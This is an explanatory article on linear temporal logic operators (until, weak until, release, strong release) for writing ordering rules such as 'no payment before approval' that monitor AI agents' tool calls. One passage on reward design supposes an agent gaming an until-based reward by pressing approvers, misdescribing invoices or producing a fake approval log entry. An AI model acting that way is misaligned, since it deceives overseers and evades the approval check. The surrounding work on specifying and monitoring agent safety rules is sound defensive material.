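# Until, weak until, release and strong release: temporal logic operators for writing safety rules for agents

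## Runs, events and the basic operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating rules about the order of events. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run of a system, which is everything the system did, step by step, from the start. The logic is called "linear" because a run is a single line of steps, without branches for things that might have happened instead. Engineers use LTL to specify and check hardware and software. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model works on a task by calling tools such as a search function, a file editor or a payment service.

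Many safety rules for agents have the form "do not do X until Y". For example, an agent that handles a company's payment requests might be allowed to pay out money only after a person approves. To write that rule in LTL, we first need a notation for runs.

### Traces, steps and atomic propositions

Here is one run of the payment agent, as a log might show it.

| Step | Tool call | Result | What is true at this step |
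|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the payment request | An invoice for $400 | request |
| 1 | Send the approver a message | Delivered | ask |
| 2 | Fetch the approver's reply | "Approved" | approve |
| 3 | Transfer the money | Completed | pay |

LTL uses only the last column. Each entry in it is an atomic proposition, a basic statement that is true or false at each step. For example, "pay" is true at step 3 and false at steps 0, 1 and 2. Whether an atomic proposition is true can depend on the result of a call as well as on the call itself. If the approver had replied "no", "approve" would be false at step 2, even though the agent would have made the same call.

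A trace is the sequence of steps in one run, each step recording which propositions are true at that moment. The trace above is, for short: request, ask, approve, pay. In symbols a trace is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, …, where sᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i, so that here s₀ = {request} and s₃ = {pay}. The standard definitions assume that the sequence never ends. A short trace like this one therefore continues with empty steps, at which none of the four events happens. (Runs that really stop need slightly different definitions.)

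Designers divide a run into steps in different ways. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, treat an agent's run as a log of events and leave the choice of events to whoever designs the checking. Much of the work they survey puts the events at the boundary between the language model and its tools, for instance when a tool returns a result. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives each agent action one position in the trace. It records a tool's result with the call that produced it and uses new input to update the agent's context, so neither takes up its own position. *AgentLTL* (2026) also ties each event to a recorded call and its response. All examples from here on also treat one tool call with its result as a step, with one event per step unless otherwise stated.

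Whether a rule holds can depend on how the log records events. Barke and Murali describe a rule that forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires the resource and then hands the work to a sub-agent. The same run may satisfy the rule in a log that records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, and break it in a log that records the release after the sub-agent has finished. The payment agent has a simpler version of this problem. If a log recorded a whole exchange with the approver as one step, "approve" and "pay" could both be true at that step, and nobody could tell from the trace which came first.

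### Next, eventually and always

LTL keeps the connectives of ordinary logic, ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators that refer to positions along the trace. Three of these operators take a single formula φ, which may be an atomic proposition or a longer formula.

- Next: X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- Eventually: F φ is true at step i if φ is true at some step j ≥ i.
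- Always: G φ is true at step i if φ is true at every step j ≥ i.

The letters F and G come from "finally" and "globally". Each row below pairs a trace that makes the formula true with one that makes it false.

| Formula | In words | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ask | The second step is a question to the approver | request, ask, approve, pay | request, pay |
| F pay | The agent pays at some point | request, ask, approve, pay | request, ask |
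| G ¬pay | The agent never pays | request, ask | request, ask, approve, pay |

The traces in the last two rows are swapped because "never pays" is the negation of "pays at some point". In general, G ¬φ and ¬F φ are the same rule.

Because the definitions use "≥", the present counts as part of the future, so F pay is true at step 3 of the payment run, where the agent is paying. In everyday English, someone who says that the agent "will pay" usually means later than now.

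Always and eventually can both be evaluated one step at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* lists the equivalence G φ ↔ (φ ∧ X G φ) among the axioms of LTL. It means that φ is always true from now on exactly when φ is true now and always true from the next step. For eventually, the matching equivalence is F φ ↔ (φ ∨ X F φ). In the payment run, "pay" is false at steps 0, 1 and 2, so at each of these steps the value of F pay depends on its value at the next step. At step 3 "pay" is true, so F pay is true at all four steps. A program can evaluate a formula this way during the run, carrying forward at each step only the part that is still undecided.

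### Truth at the first step

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, the paper that brought temporal logic to the study of software, Pnueli (1977) likewise treats the initial state s₀ as the present, so p with no operator in front means only that p holds in s₀.

The formula ¬pay rules out a payment only at step 0, even if its writer meant to ban all payments. It is true on the trace "request, ask, approve, pay" because the agent does not pay at step 0. For the same reason, it is true on "request, pay", where the agent pays without asking anybody. It is false only on runs that open with a payment. A rule like "do not pay" in a company's handbook holds from the day it appears until somebody withdraws it, but an LTL formula needs an operator to express a lasting ban. G ¬pay uses the operator G to forbid payment at every step.

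The same goes for conditional rules. Pnueli lists p → F q and G(p → F q) as separate formulas with different meanings. With the payment agent's propositions, request → F pay means that if the run opens with a request, a payment eventually follows. G(request → F pay) means that a payment eventually follows every request. The trace "request, ask, approve, pay, request" satisfies the first formula but not the second, because it ends without a payment after the second request.

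G ¬pay applies at every step, but it is too strict for the payment agent because it also forbids payments that a person has approved. A better combination of X, F and G would have to express the actual rule, which is no payment before an approval. G(pay → F approve) gets the order wrong, because it requires an approval at the time of the payment or afterwards. Adding F approve only guarantees that an approval happens at some point.

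No combination of X, F and G works. To see why, choose a number n and compare two endless runs. The first repeats n empty steps, an approval, n empty steps and a payment for ever. The second is the same except that approvals and payments are swapped. The first run obeys the rule and the second breaks it. Yet dropping the first n + 1 steps of either run gives the other. Anything that is true at some later point of one is therefore true at some later point of the other, so a formula that begins with F or G has the same truth value on both. X refers to particular steps, but only as many steps ahead as there are X's in the formula, and if n is larger than that number, those steps are empty in both runs. So for any formula built from these operators, we can choose n so that the formula has the same truth value on both runs, even though only the first obeys the rule. The logic needs an operator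 that connects what holds now with the first occurrence of something later, which until and its relatives provide.

### From tense logic to programs

Temporal logic began in philosophy. From the early 1950s the logician Arthur Prior developed what he called tense logic, in which a sentence can be true at one time and false at another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to clarify old disputes about determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom, including an ancient argument by Diodorus that something is possible only if it is or will be the case. Prior had four operators: P ("it was at some point the case that"), H ("it has always been the case that"), F and G. His F and G excluded the present moment, while those of LTL include it. In 1967 he also mentioned a "next" operator, which became important only later.

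Hans Kamp added the operators "since" and "until" in his 1968 doctoral thesis. The encyclopedia's example of "until" is "I will keep trying until I succeed". Kamp also proved that, when time is continuous and does not branch, these two operators can express every temporal operator definable in first-order logic. Such operators are those one can describe with phrases such as "there is a later moment at which" and "at every moment between".

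Pnueli applied the idea to computing in a 1977 paper. At the time, a program was usually considered correct if it halted and returned the right output for its input. This definition does not fit an operating system, which should not halt and whose correctness depends on how it responds to requests as they arrive. Pnueli instead proposed two basic concepts, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality means that one situation guarantees that another will follow. F and G are enough to express both, and his system did not include next or until.

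The founding paper thus does not cover rules about one event coming before another. Pnueli ranked properties by how many distinct points in time are needed to state them. Invariance needs one and eventuality needs two. His example of an ordering rule needs four: if user A requests a resource and user B requests it later, then A eventually receives it, and B does not receive it at any moment in between. Pnueli called this kind of rule interesting but limited the paper to the two simpler cases. In 1980, Gabbay and colleagues gave the first explicit axioms for LTL as people use it today, with next and until alongside always. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) traces the history from the logicians of the 1950s to PSL, a language for specifying properties that was an industrial standard by 2003.

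### Why checking one action at a time is not enough

An agent's reasoning has no outside effect until the agent calls a tool. A tool call can move money, delete a file or send an email, and often nobody can undo it. Rules for agents therefore tend to attach to tool calls, and many concern order. Barke and Murali list several: authenticate before changing an account, validate the recipients before sending confidential information, run the tests before committing code, and obtain confirmation before submitting an exchange. They also point out that a call can be well formed and still be wrong given what came before it. For example, a refund call may carry a valid order number and amount even though the customer has not yet sent the item back.

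Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its payment tool, and the filter sees each proposed call on its own, with the name of the tool, the payee and the amount. Compare two runs:

- request, ask, approve, pay
- request, ask, pay

The payment call is identical in both runs. A filter that checks only the call must treat both the same way, so it either blocks the payment that a person approved or allows the one that nobody approved. Better classification does not help, because the call does not show whether anyone approved the payment.

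The payment tool could require an approval code as an argument, and the filter could reject any call without one. But the agent might invent a code or reuse an old one, so the filter would still need the history to check that the approver issued the code earlier in the run and that no previous payment used it. Alternatively, the accounting system could keep an "approved" field for each invoice, which the filter reads before every payment. This works if someone has built the field and keeps it accurate, because the field then records the one past event that matters. Not every system has such a field for every rule, and *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on a guardrail system for tool-using agents, starts from the observation that many policies cannot be expressed over the current state alone.

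Inspecting the agent's final answer fails for a similar reason. *AgentLTL* contrasts two runs that end in the same answer. In one, the agent searched, read a file and found support for what it wrote, while in the other it made no retrieval calls. Someone who read only the answer could not tell which run produced it.

Much of the current protection for agents checks one call at a time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the defences that ship with such agents as mostly rule-based. It notes that those tested in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, check a single call or prompt, though some other rule engines keep a record of earlier events.

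Systems built for ordering rules check the history at each call. *Sapien* (2026) checks whether the calls so far, plus the proposed one, form a valid beginning of some permitted sequence. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has a "Before" rule type, which allows a call to one tool only if a call to another tool came earlier. *LEANGUARD* uses operators that look back from the present event, including "once" (a matching event occurred earlier) and "since". For the payment agent, the backward-looking rule would be G(pay → P approve), where P is Prior's operator for the past. It means that whenever the agent pays, an approval has already occurred. Standard LTL has no past operators, so the same rule has to look forward from step 0 and ban payment until an approval comes.

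## What until, weak until, release and strong release say

LTL has four operators for a condition that must hold until some event ends it. In the payment agent's rule, the condition is "no payment" and the event is "approve". Below, p stands for the condition and q for the event, so p is ¬pay and q is approve. Two yes-or-no questions separate the operators:

- Must q happen at all?
- Must p still hold at the step where q first happens?

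| | q must happen | q may never happen |
|---|---|---|
| p must hold at every step before the first q | Until: p U q | Weak until: p W q |
| p must hold at every step before the first q and at that step too | Strong release: q M p | Release: q R p |

If q never happens, weak until and release require p to hold for ever.

The name "release" describes the role of q, since an approval releases the agent from the ban on payments. Release and strong release take the releasing event on the left, so the four payment formulas are ¬pay U approve, ¬pay W approve, approve R ¬pay and approve M ¬pay.

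### Exact definitions

As with next, eventually and always, the definitions fix when a formula is true at step i of an endless trace.

- Until: p U q is true at step i if q is true at some step j ≥ i and p is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j.
- Weak until: p W q is true at step i if p U q is true at step i, or if p is true at every step k ≥ i.
- Strong release: q M p is true at step i if q is true at some step j ≥ i and p is true at every step k with i ≤ k ≤ j.
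- Release: q R p is true at step i if q M p is true at step i, or if p is true at every step k ≥ i.

*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) defines until this way. *Equivalences of LTL Formulas* (Kfoury, 2018), a course handout, gives the same conditions for weak until and release. The only difference between until and strong release is that until requires p at every step k < j, while strong release requires it at every step k ≤ j, which includes step j itself.

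The definitions require some step with q, while the table above refers to the first one. These are equivalent because if any step j meets the conditions, so does the first step with q. It comes no later than j, so p doesn't have to hold at any extra steps.

If q is true at step i, we can take j = i. Then p does not have to hold at any step, so p U q is true at i whatever the value of p. A run with an approval and a payment in its first step therefore satisfies ¬pay U approve. It does not satisfy approve M ¬pay, because strong release also requires ¬pay to hold at the step of the approval.

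None of the four payment formulas restricts what happens after the first approval. In English, "I will wait until you arrive" suggests that the waiting then stops, but in LTL p may or may not keep holding after q holds. A run with an approval and no payment satisfies all four formulas, and so does a run with one approval followed by ten payments.

The scope of ¬ also changes what a formula means. Jackson (2023), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, gives ¬ a higher precedence than U, R and W, so ¬pay U approve means (¬pay) U approve. The formula ¬(pay U approve) is instead true on every run that starts with only a request, because pay U approve is false when neither "pay" nor "approve" holds at step 0. An agent that reads a request and then pays without approval therefore satisfies this second formula.

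### The four operators on four runs

Each run below starts with a request and continues with empty steps after its last event. The third run breaks the convention of one event per step so that an approval and a payment can happen in the same step.

| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, then payment | request | approve | pay |
| Waiting for ever | request | (empty) | (empty) |
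| Approval and payment together | request | approve, pay | (empty) |
| Payment, then approval | request | pay | approve |

The four formulas have these values at step 0:

| Formula | Approval, then payment | Waiting for ever | Approval and payment together | Payment, then approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬pay U approve | true | false | true | false |
| ¬pay W approve | true | true | true | false |
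| approve R ¬pay | true | true | false | false |
| approve M ¬pay | true | false | false | false |

In the approval-then-payment case, the only approval comes at step 1 and the agent pays later. The agent does not pay at step 0, so until and weak until are true. It does not pay at step 1 either, so strong release and release are also true.

When the agent waits for ever, no step has an approval, so until and strong release are false. The agent never pays, so p holds at every step, and weak until and release are true by their second alternative.

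*Approval and payment together.* The approval comes at step 1. Until only requires that there be no payment at step 0, and there is none, so until and weak until are true. Strong release also requires that there be no payment at step 1, but the agent pays then, so strong release is false. Release would still be true if the agent never paid, but it does, so release is also false.

When the agent pays at step 1 and the approval comes at step 2, until and strong release are false. Weak until and release are also false, because their second alternative requires a run with no payment.

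Strong release is the strictest of the four operators, and any run that satisfies it satisfies the other three. Weak until is the most permissive, and any run that satisfies one of the others satisfies it. Neither until nor release implies the other, since the waiting run satisfies release but not until, and the run with approval and payment together satisfies until but not release. A run satisfies strong release exactly when it satisfies both until and release, and it satisfies weak until exactly when it satisfies at least one of them.

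If a log never records two events in one step, an approval and a payment cannot occur in the same step. For the payment agent, this means that until has the same value as strong release on every run, and weak until has the same value as release.

### Writing one operator in terms of another

In the following laws, "=" means that both sides have the same truth value at every step of every trace.

- p W q = (p U q) ∨ G p. This is the definition of weak until in symbols.
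- p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q. If p U q is true, then q happens and p W q is true. Conversely, suppose that p W q is true and q happens. Either p U q is true already, or p holds for ever, in which case p holds at every step before q and p U q is true again.
- q M p = p U (p ∧ q). The right side needs a step where p and q are both true, with p true at every earlier step. So p holds up to and including a step with q, which is what strong release demands.
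- q R p = p W (p ∧ q). By the definition of weak until, the right side is p U (p ∧ q) or G p. The law for strong release turns this into (q M p) ∨ G p, which is the definition of release.
- F q = true U q. The condition "true" holds at every step, so the only remaining demand is that q happens.
- G p = false R p. The event "false" never happens, so nothing ever releases the run from p.

Amjad and colleagues use the last two laws as definitions. In their version of LTL, next and until are the only basic temporal operators, and always, eventually and release are abbreviations.

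Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, part of an online catalogue of common rules and their formulas, gives two more ways to write p W q. One is F ¬p → (p U q). It follows from the definition, since "A or B" means "if not B, then A", and the negation of G p is F ¬p. For the payment agent it becomes F pay → (¬pay U approve), which means that if the agent ever pays, an approval comes and no payment comes before it. The other is p U (q ∨ G p), in which p holds until either q happens or p holds for ever from then on. According to the catalogue, weak until often makes its formulas easier to understand.

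Weak until can also be written with release, as p W q = q R (p ∨ q). Before the first q, q is false, so p ∨ q is true only if p is. At the step where q first happens, p ∨ q is true whether or not p is. The right side therefore requires p at every step before the first q, but p may be false at the step where q happens. If q never happens, the right side requires p forever. This form is useful in tools that have release but not weak until.

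### Negation and the two dualities

Suppose we want to describe the runs that break a rule. We could put ¬ in front of the whole formula, but ¬(¬pay W approve) is hard to read. Two laws, called dualities, move the negation inside:

- ¬(p U q) = ¬p R ¬q
- ¬(p W q) = ¬p M ¬q

Both laws keep p and q in the same order but swap their roles. In p U q, the left side is the condition and the right side is the event that ends it, whereas in ¬p R ¬q, the left side is the event that releases the condition on the right. Release's operand order is awkward to read, but it keeps these laws simple.

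To prove the law for until, suppose that p U q is false at step i. Then for every step j ≥ i, either q is false at j or p is false at some step from i to j − 1. If p is true at every step from i onwards, q must be false at all of them. Otherwise, let m be the first step from i onwards where p is false. Since p is true from i to m − 1, q must be false from i to m. After m, q can be true or false, because p is already false at m. So ¬q holds up to and including the first step where ¬p holds, or for ever if there is no such step, which is the meaning of ¬p R ¬q. The argument also works in reverse, so ¬(p U q) and ¬p R ¬q are equivalent.

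The law for weak until then takes three lines:

- ¬(p W q) = ¬((p U q) ∨ G p) = ¬(p U q) ∧ ¬G p
- ¬(p U q) ∧ ¬G p = (¬p R ¬q) ∧ F ¬p
- (¬p R ¬q) ∧ F ¬p = ¬p M ¬q

The last line holds because strong release is release plus the requirement that the releasing event happens. Negating both sides of each duality gives the laws for the other two operators, ¬(p R q) = ¬p U ¬q and ¬(p M q) = ¬p W ¬q.

For the payment agent, ¬(¬pay W approve) becomes pay M ¬approve, which means that a payment happens and no approval comes before it or at the same step. Of the four runs above, this is true only on "payment, then approval", the only run on which weak until is false. ¬(¬pay U approve) becomes pay R ¬approve, which is true on that run and on the waiting run.

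Model checkers, which are programs that examine all possible runs of a system model, look for a run that satisfies the negation of the rule. Any such run is a counterexample. According to *LTL*, a 1997 manual page for the model checker Spin, users should enter the negation of the rule, and the program reports every run that satisfies it as a violation. In the nuXmv model checker, users enter the rule itself. The program then constructs the behaviours that make the rule false and combines them with the model (Bozzano, Cavada and colleagues, 2019, *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual*).

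Many of the algorithms behind such programs expect every ¬ to stand directly in front of an atomic proposition. The dualities make this possible, together with the laws ¬G φ = F ¬φ, ¬F φ = G ¬φ and ¬X φ = X ¬φ. Take a formula under which every request starts a new ban on payments, G(request → (¬pay W approve)). Pushing a negation inward changes it in two steps:

1. ¬G(request → (¬pay W approve)) becomes F(request ∧ ¬(¬pay W approve)).
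2. F(request ∧ ¬(¬pay W approve)) becomes F(request ∧ (pay M ¬approve)).

The result describes a violation, in which a request occurs at some point and, from then on, a payment occurs without an approval before it or at the same time.

This method needs a dual for every operator, according to lecture slides from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. For negated untils, the slides use weak until instead of release, with the law ¬(p U q) = (p ∧ ¬q) W (¬p ∧ ¬q). The law is correct, but p and q each appear twice on the right side. If q contains another until, applying the law again doubles that until's operands, and after ten nested untils the innermost formula appears 1,024 times. With release, each operand appears only once, so the formula hardly grows.

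### Evaluating the operators one step at a time

The one-step equivalences for always and eventually are examples of expansion laws. The four new operators have such laws too.

| Operator | Expansion law |
|---|---|
| Until | p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q)) |
| Weak until | p W q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p W q)) |
| Release | q R p = p ∧ (q ∨ X(q R p)) |
| Strong release | q M p = p ∧ (q ∨ X(q M p)) |

The until formula p U q is true now if q is true now. If q is false now, it must become true later, so p must be true now and p U q must be true at the next step. The release formula q R p requires p to be true now whether or not q is. If q is also true now, nothing more is required. Otherwise, q R p must be true at the next step.

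A program could evaluate ¬pay W approve on the run "payment, then approval" as follows. Step 0 has neither an approval nor a payment, so the formula's value there depends on its value at step 1. Step 1 has a payment and no approval, so the formula is false there, and hence also at step 0. The program can determine this before the approval arrives at step 2.

Until and weak until satisfy the same law but differ on the waiting run, so the law alone cannot define either of them. The law can be written as an equation, Z = q ∨ (p ∧ X Z), where Z is an unknown list of truth values, one for each step. On the waiting run, q is false and p is true at every step, so the equation reduces to Z = X Z, which means that each value equals the next. A list of all "true" values and a list of all "false" values both solve this equation.

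If every person in an endless queue answers a question with "the same as the person behind me", they may all mean yes or all mean no. Asking further down the line never settles which, because nobody gives an answer of their own. Until corresponds to "no" for everybody, because the approval never comes, while weak until corresponds to "yes" for everybody, because no payment ever breaks the rule.

On any run, each solution Z lies between until and weak until:

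- Wherever p U q is true, Z must be true. Some later (or present) step has q, which makes Z true there. At every step in between, p holds, so the equation makes Z true at the step before, and so on back to the present.
- Wherever p W q is false, Z must be false. At some step p is false, and q has not happened up to and including that step. The equation makes Z false there, then at the step before, and so on back to the present.

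Solutions can differ only at steps where p W q is true and p U q is false, meaning that p holds forever and q never comes. Until is false at all these steps, so it is the least solution, the one true at the fewest steps, while weak until is true at all of them, so it is the greatest. *Liveness Properties in Geometric Logic for Domain-Theoretic Streams* (2023) proves the general result, following the textbook by Baier and Katoen.

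We can also compute the two solutions from different starting points. For until, we start with "false" at every step and repeatedly apply the right side of the equation. On the run "request, ask, approve", the first round makes step 2 true, because the approval is there. The second round adds step 1, and the third adds step 0. On the waiting run, no round adds a step. Amjad and colleagues build up the runs that satisfy until similarly, starting with runs that satisfy q and repeatedly adding a step at the front where p holds. For weak until, we start with "true" at every step, and each round removes steps that lead to a payment without approval. On the waiting run there is nothing to remove, so every step stays true.

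Release and strong release also share a law. Negation exchanges "true" and "false", so it turns a least solution into a greatest one and vice versa. Until is a least solution, so its dual, release, is a greatest one. Weak until is a greatest solution, so its dual, strong release, is a least one. In both pairs, the operator that requires q to happen is the least solution.

The difference matters for programs that turn LTL formulas into automata, which are machines that read a trace step by step. An automaton built only from the expansion law for until would accept the waiting run, because it could postpone the approval at every step. The translation therefore adds a separate acceptance condition for each until, to reject runs that postpone q for ever.

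### Notation in papers and tools

The usual notation puts the condition on the left in p U q and p W q, and on the right in q R p and q M p, but some sources differ. *LeanLTL* (2025), a paper on temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, puts the condition of release on the left, explaining p R q as "p is true up until and including the point where q is true". *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), which maps its own language for describing goals onto LTL, puts the condition of strong release on the left. Its formal definition also requires the releasing event to come after the present step, while the usual definition allows the present step too. *Revision Note*, a University of Cambridge handout on temporal logic, puts the condition of weak until on the right, reading a W b as "as long as a is false, b must be true". It therefore lists G p = false W p, although in the usual notation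 false W p means only that p is true now.

Copying a formula from one convention into another can change its meaning. If somebody writes ¬pay R approve instead of approve R ¬pay, the approval becomes the condition and the absence of a payment releases it, so the formula requires an approval at every step up to and including the first one without a payment. All four runs above start with a request and have no approval or payment at step 0, so the formula is false on all of them at that step.

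Tools use different symbols and offer different operators. The table includes PSL, the industrial specification language, which nuXmv partly supports alongside LTL.

| Tool or language | Until | Weak until | Release | Strong release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | U | W | R | M |
| Spin, 1997 manual page | U | none | V | none |
| nuXmv 2.0.0, LTL | U | none | V | none |
| TuLiP | U | not in the general syntax | V or R | none |
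| PSL | until! | until | until_ | until!_ |

Spot, a library for LTL formulas and automata (latest version 2.15.1, April 2026), has all four operators. Its *Essential Temporal Logic Types* describes release as the dual of until and strong release as the dual of weak until. Spot's parser also accepts Spin's V. The documentation of Engee, a modelling platform that supports Spin, lists weak until as W or "weakuntil". TuLiP, a toolbox for designing control systems, borrows much of its formula syntax from Spin, and its *Specifications* leaves out weak until except for one parser.

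The laws above make it easy to replace an operator that a tool lacks. In nuXmv, where "!" means not, "&" means and, and "|" means or, the weak until formula for the payment agent becomes `approve V (!pay | approve)`, and the strong release formula becomes `!pay U (!pay & approve)`.

The four PSL operators differ in the same two ways as the LTL operators. An exclamation mark means that the event must happen, and an underscore means that the condition must still hold at the step of the event. The condition is always on the left. PSL's plain "until" is weak, so it allows waiting forever for the event, which LTL's strong "until" forbids.

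Chains of untils need parentheses because tools group them differently. According to Spot's *Common input and output options for LTL/PSL formulas*, Spot parses a U b U c as a U (b U c), while Spin parses it as (a U b) U c. The two readings of "request U ask U approve" differ on a run with a request at step 0 and an approval at step 1, where the agent never asks. Spot's reading is true because ask U approve is true once the approval arrives. Spin's reading is false because request U ask would have to be true at step 0, which requires the agent to ask at some point. Spot therefore prints parentheses around untils by default.

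If the operands are in the right order, two of the four runs are enough to identify which operator an unfamiliar symbol stands for. If the payment formula is true on the waiting run, the operator does not require the event to happen. If the formula is true on the run where approval and payment happen together, the condition does not have to hold at the step where the event happens.

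## Writing "do not do X until Y"

The rule "do not pay until a person approves" can plausibly be translated as ¬pay U approve, ¬pay W approve or approve R ¬pay. These formulas differ only on runs where nobody ever approves and on runs where the first approval and a payment happen in the same step, so whoever writes the rule has to decide what counts as a violation in those two cases.

### When the approval never comes

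Suppose an invoice is fraudulent. The agent asks the approver, who refuses, and the agent never pays. The agent has done what the company wanted, but ¬pay U approve is false, as it is on any run without an approval, so the approver's refusal counts as the agent's failure. The other two formulas are true on this run.

Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, chose weak until for this reason. Their system checks radio exchanges between pilots and controllers, and one of its rules is that an aircraft may not land before the controller clears it. In short form, the rule is ¬landed W cleared. With until, an aircraft that never landed would break the rule whenever the recording contained no clearance. (The formal definition of W in the paper joins its two cases with "and" instead of "or". Read literally, it would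 make every landing a violation, but the accompanying explanation gives the usual meaning.)

Papers on AI agents also use weak until for such rules. *MENTOR* (2026), which describes a system for controlling tool calls, uses it to forbid travel bookings until the agent has checked the distance. A separate requirement says that the requested booking must eventually succeed. Where W is missing, authors write out its two cases. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* expresses "refund only after a policy check" as (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists a formula of the same form under "precedence" in Declare, a language of rule templates for business processes.

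The choice matters more when the formula is used as a goal, for example when training gives an agent a reward of 1 for each run on which the formula is true and 0 for every other run.

| What happens | Reward with until | Reward with weak until |
|---|---|---|
| The approver refuses and the agent never pays | 0 | 1 |
| The approver refuses and the agent pays anyway | 0 | 0 |
| The approver agrees and then the agent pays | 1 | 1 |

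This argument is based on the definitions, not on experiments. With until, an agent that cannot get approval receives 0 whether or not it pays, so the reward does not discourage it from paying without approval. The agent also gains from any approval, however obtained, so it could ask repeatedly, look for a more lenient approver, describe the invoice misleadingly, or produce a log entry that counts as an approval. With weak until, an agent that waits without paying already receives the full reward, and none of these actions would increase it.

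If weak until is the goal, an agent that does nothing also gets the full reward, so training would need a second reward for useful work. Rewarding completed payments would again give the agent a reason to press for approvals, although it would still lose the first reward if it paid without one. It would be better to reward something the agent controls. For example, G(request → F ask) requires the agent to ask the approver after every request but leaves the answer to the approver.

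Until is the right operator when the agent must always carry out the prerequisite. "Do not migrate the database until you have backed it up" may mean that the backup must happen even if the migration does not, and ¬migrate U backup expresses that requirement.

### When approval and payment share a step

The choice between weak until and release matters only if an approval and a payment can appear in the same step of the log. If the log does not show which came first, release is the cautious choice, because it forbids a payment in the step of the first approval. Weak until is better if the approval is known to come first within the step, as when a single tool call records the approval and then transfers the money.

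Published versions of the rule differ on whether X and Y can happen in the same step. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) describes a catalogue of common rules in which the enabling event must come strictly before the event it enables, as with release. The online catalogue, Specification Patterns, now gives the weak until formula, which allows both events in the same step. The "Before" rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* works like release, since it can refer only to the outputs of strictly earlier tool calls.

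### Looking back from the payment

The rule can also start from the payment and look back, using past-time operators that mirror the future-time ones. The definitions below follow *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024), except that steps are numbered from 0.

- Previous: Y φ is true at step i if i > 0 and φ is true at step i − 1.
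- Once: O φ is true at step i if φ is true at some step j ≤ i.
- Historically: H φ is true at step i if φ is true at every step j ≤ i.
- Since: φ S ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≤ i and φ is true at every step k with j < k ≤ i.

"Once" includes the present, while Prior's P does not, so P φ means the same as Y O φ. At step 0 of any trace, two pairs of formulas have the same value:

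- ¬pay W approve and G(pay → O approve). Whenever the agent pays, an approval has happened at that step or earlier.
- approve R ¬pay and G(pay → Y O approve). Whenever the agent pays, an approval has happened strictly earlier.

To prove the first match, suppose ¬pay W approve is true at step 0. If the agent never pays, G(pay → O approve) is true because there is no payment to check. If it does pay, the first alternative of weak until must be true, so there is a first approval, at some step m, and no payment before m. Every payment therefore comes at step m or later, when an approval has already happened or is happening.

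Conversely, suppose that every payment has an approval at the same step or earlier. If the agent never pays, weak until is true by its second alternative. If it pays, there must be a first approval, at some step m. A payment before m would have no approval at its own step or earlier, so no payment comes before m, and ¬pay U approve is true.

The proof for release is the same, with "before m" replaced by "at or before m" and "at the same step or earlier" replaced by "strictly earlier". *AgentLTL* builds this match into its definition of release. It defines q R p as true at step i if, at each step from i onwards, either p is true or q was true at an earlier step no further back than i. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995) give a related example, the rule that no problem ever occurs without a cause. Their future-only version is ¬(¬cause U problem), which by duality is equivalent to cause R ¬problem.

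The matches hold at step 0 but can fail later. On the run "approve, pay", G(pay → O approve) is true at step 1 because the approval at step 0 still counts. ¬pay W approve is false at step 1 because it depends only on the present and future steps, which contain a payment and no approval. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, call formulas that agree at the first step of every run "initially equivalent". They warn that replacing one with another inside a longer formula with past operators can change the longer formula's meaning.

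The backward-looking form is usually easier to read when a rule lists what an action needs. Cohen and Peled's example of a robot that must visit the repair station before it enters sleep mode becomes G(sleep → O repair). A violation, such as a payment when no approval has yet been given, is also easier to read as F(pay ∧ H ¬approve) than as the equivalent pay M ¬approve. The form also suits a filter in front of a payment tool, which can check past events but not future ones. The forward-looking form is easier when an event starts a ban, as in "after a complaint, no payments until a manager has replied". It also works in the many tools that have no past operators.

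For a single prerequisite, the two forms are about equally long, but for other rules the future-only form can be much longer. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen consider the rule that any step agreeing with the first step on p₁, …, pₙ must also agree with it on p₀. With past operators, the formula's length grows in proportion to n, because the formula can refer back to the first step from any later one. Every future-only formula for the rule grows exponentially with n. Future operators alone can still express, at step 0, every rule that can be written with past operators.

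Both forms need a log that goes back far enough. Luvini and colleagues point out that a missing authorisation in a trace may mean that nobody gave one or that somebody gave one before recording began. If the approver agreed to an invoice yesterday and the log starts today, the formula is false even though the payment is legitimate.

### One approval per payment

All the formulas so far allow ten payments after a single approval. The catalogue's page for this kind of rule, *Precedence Property Pattern*, states that each later event need not have an enabling event of its own. If every payment needs a new approval, the ban has to start again after each payment:

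(¬pay W approve) ∧ G(pay → X(¬pay W approve))

The first part bans payments until the first approval. The second renews the ban in the step after every payment. On runs that end, X must be the "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step. The formula is true on "approve, pay, approve, pay" and false on "approve, pay, pay".

Luvini and colleagues use the second part for a rule about controllers. After telling an aircraft to descend, a controller may not give it another instruction of the same kind until the pilot has read the first one back.

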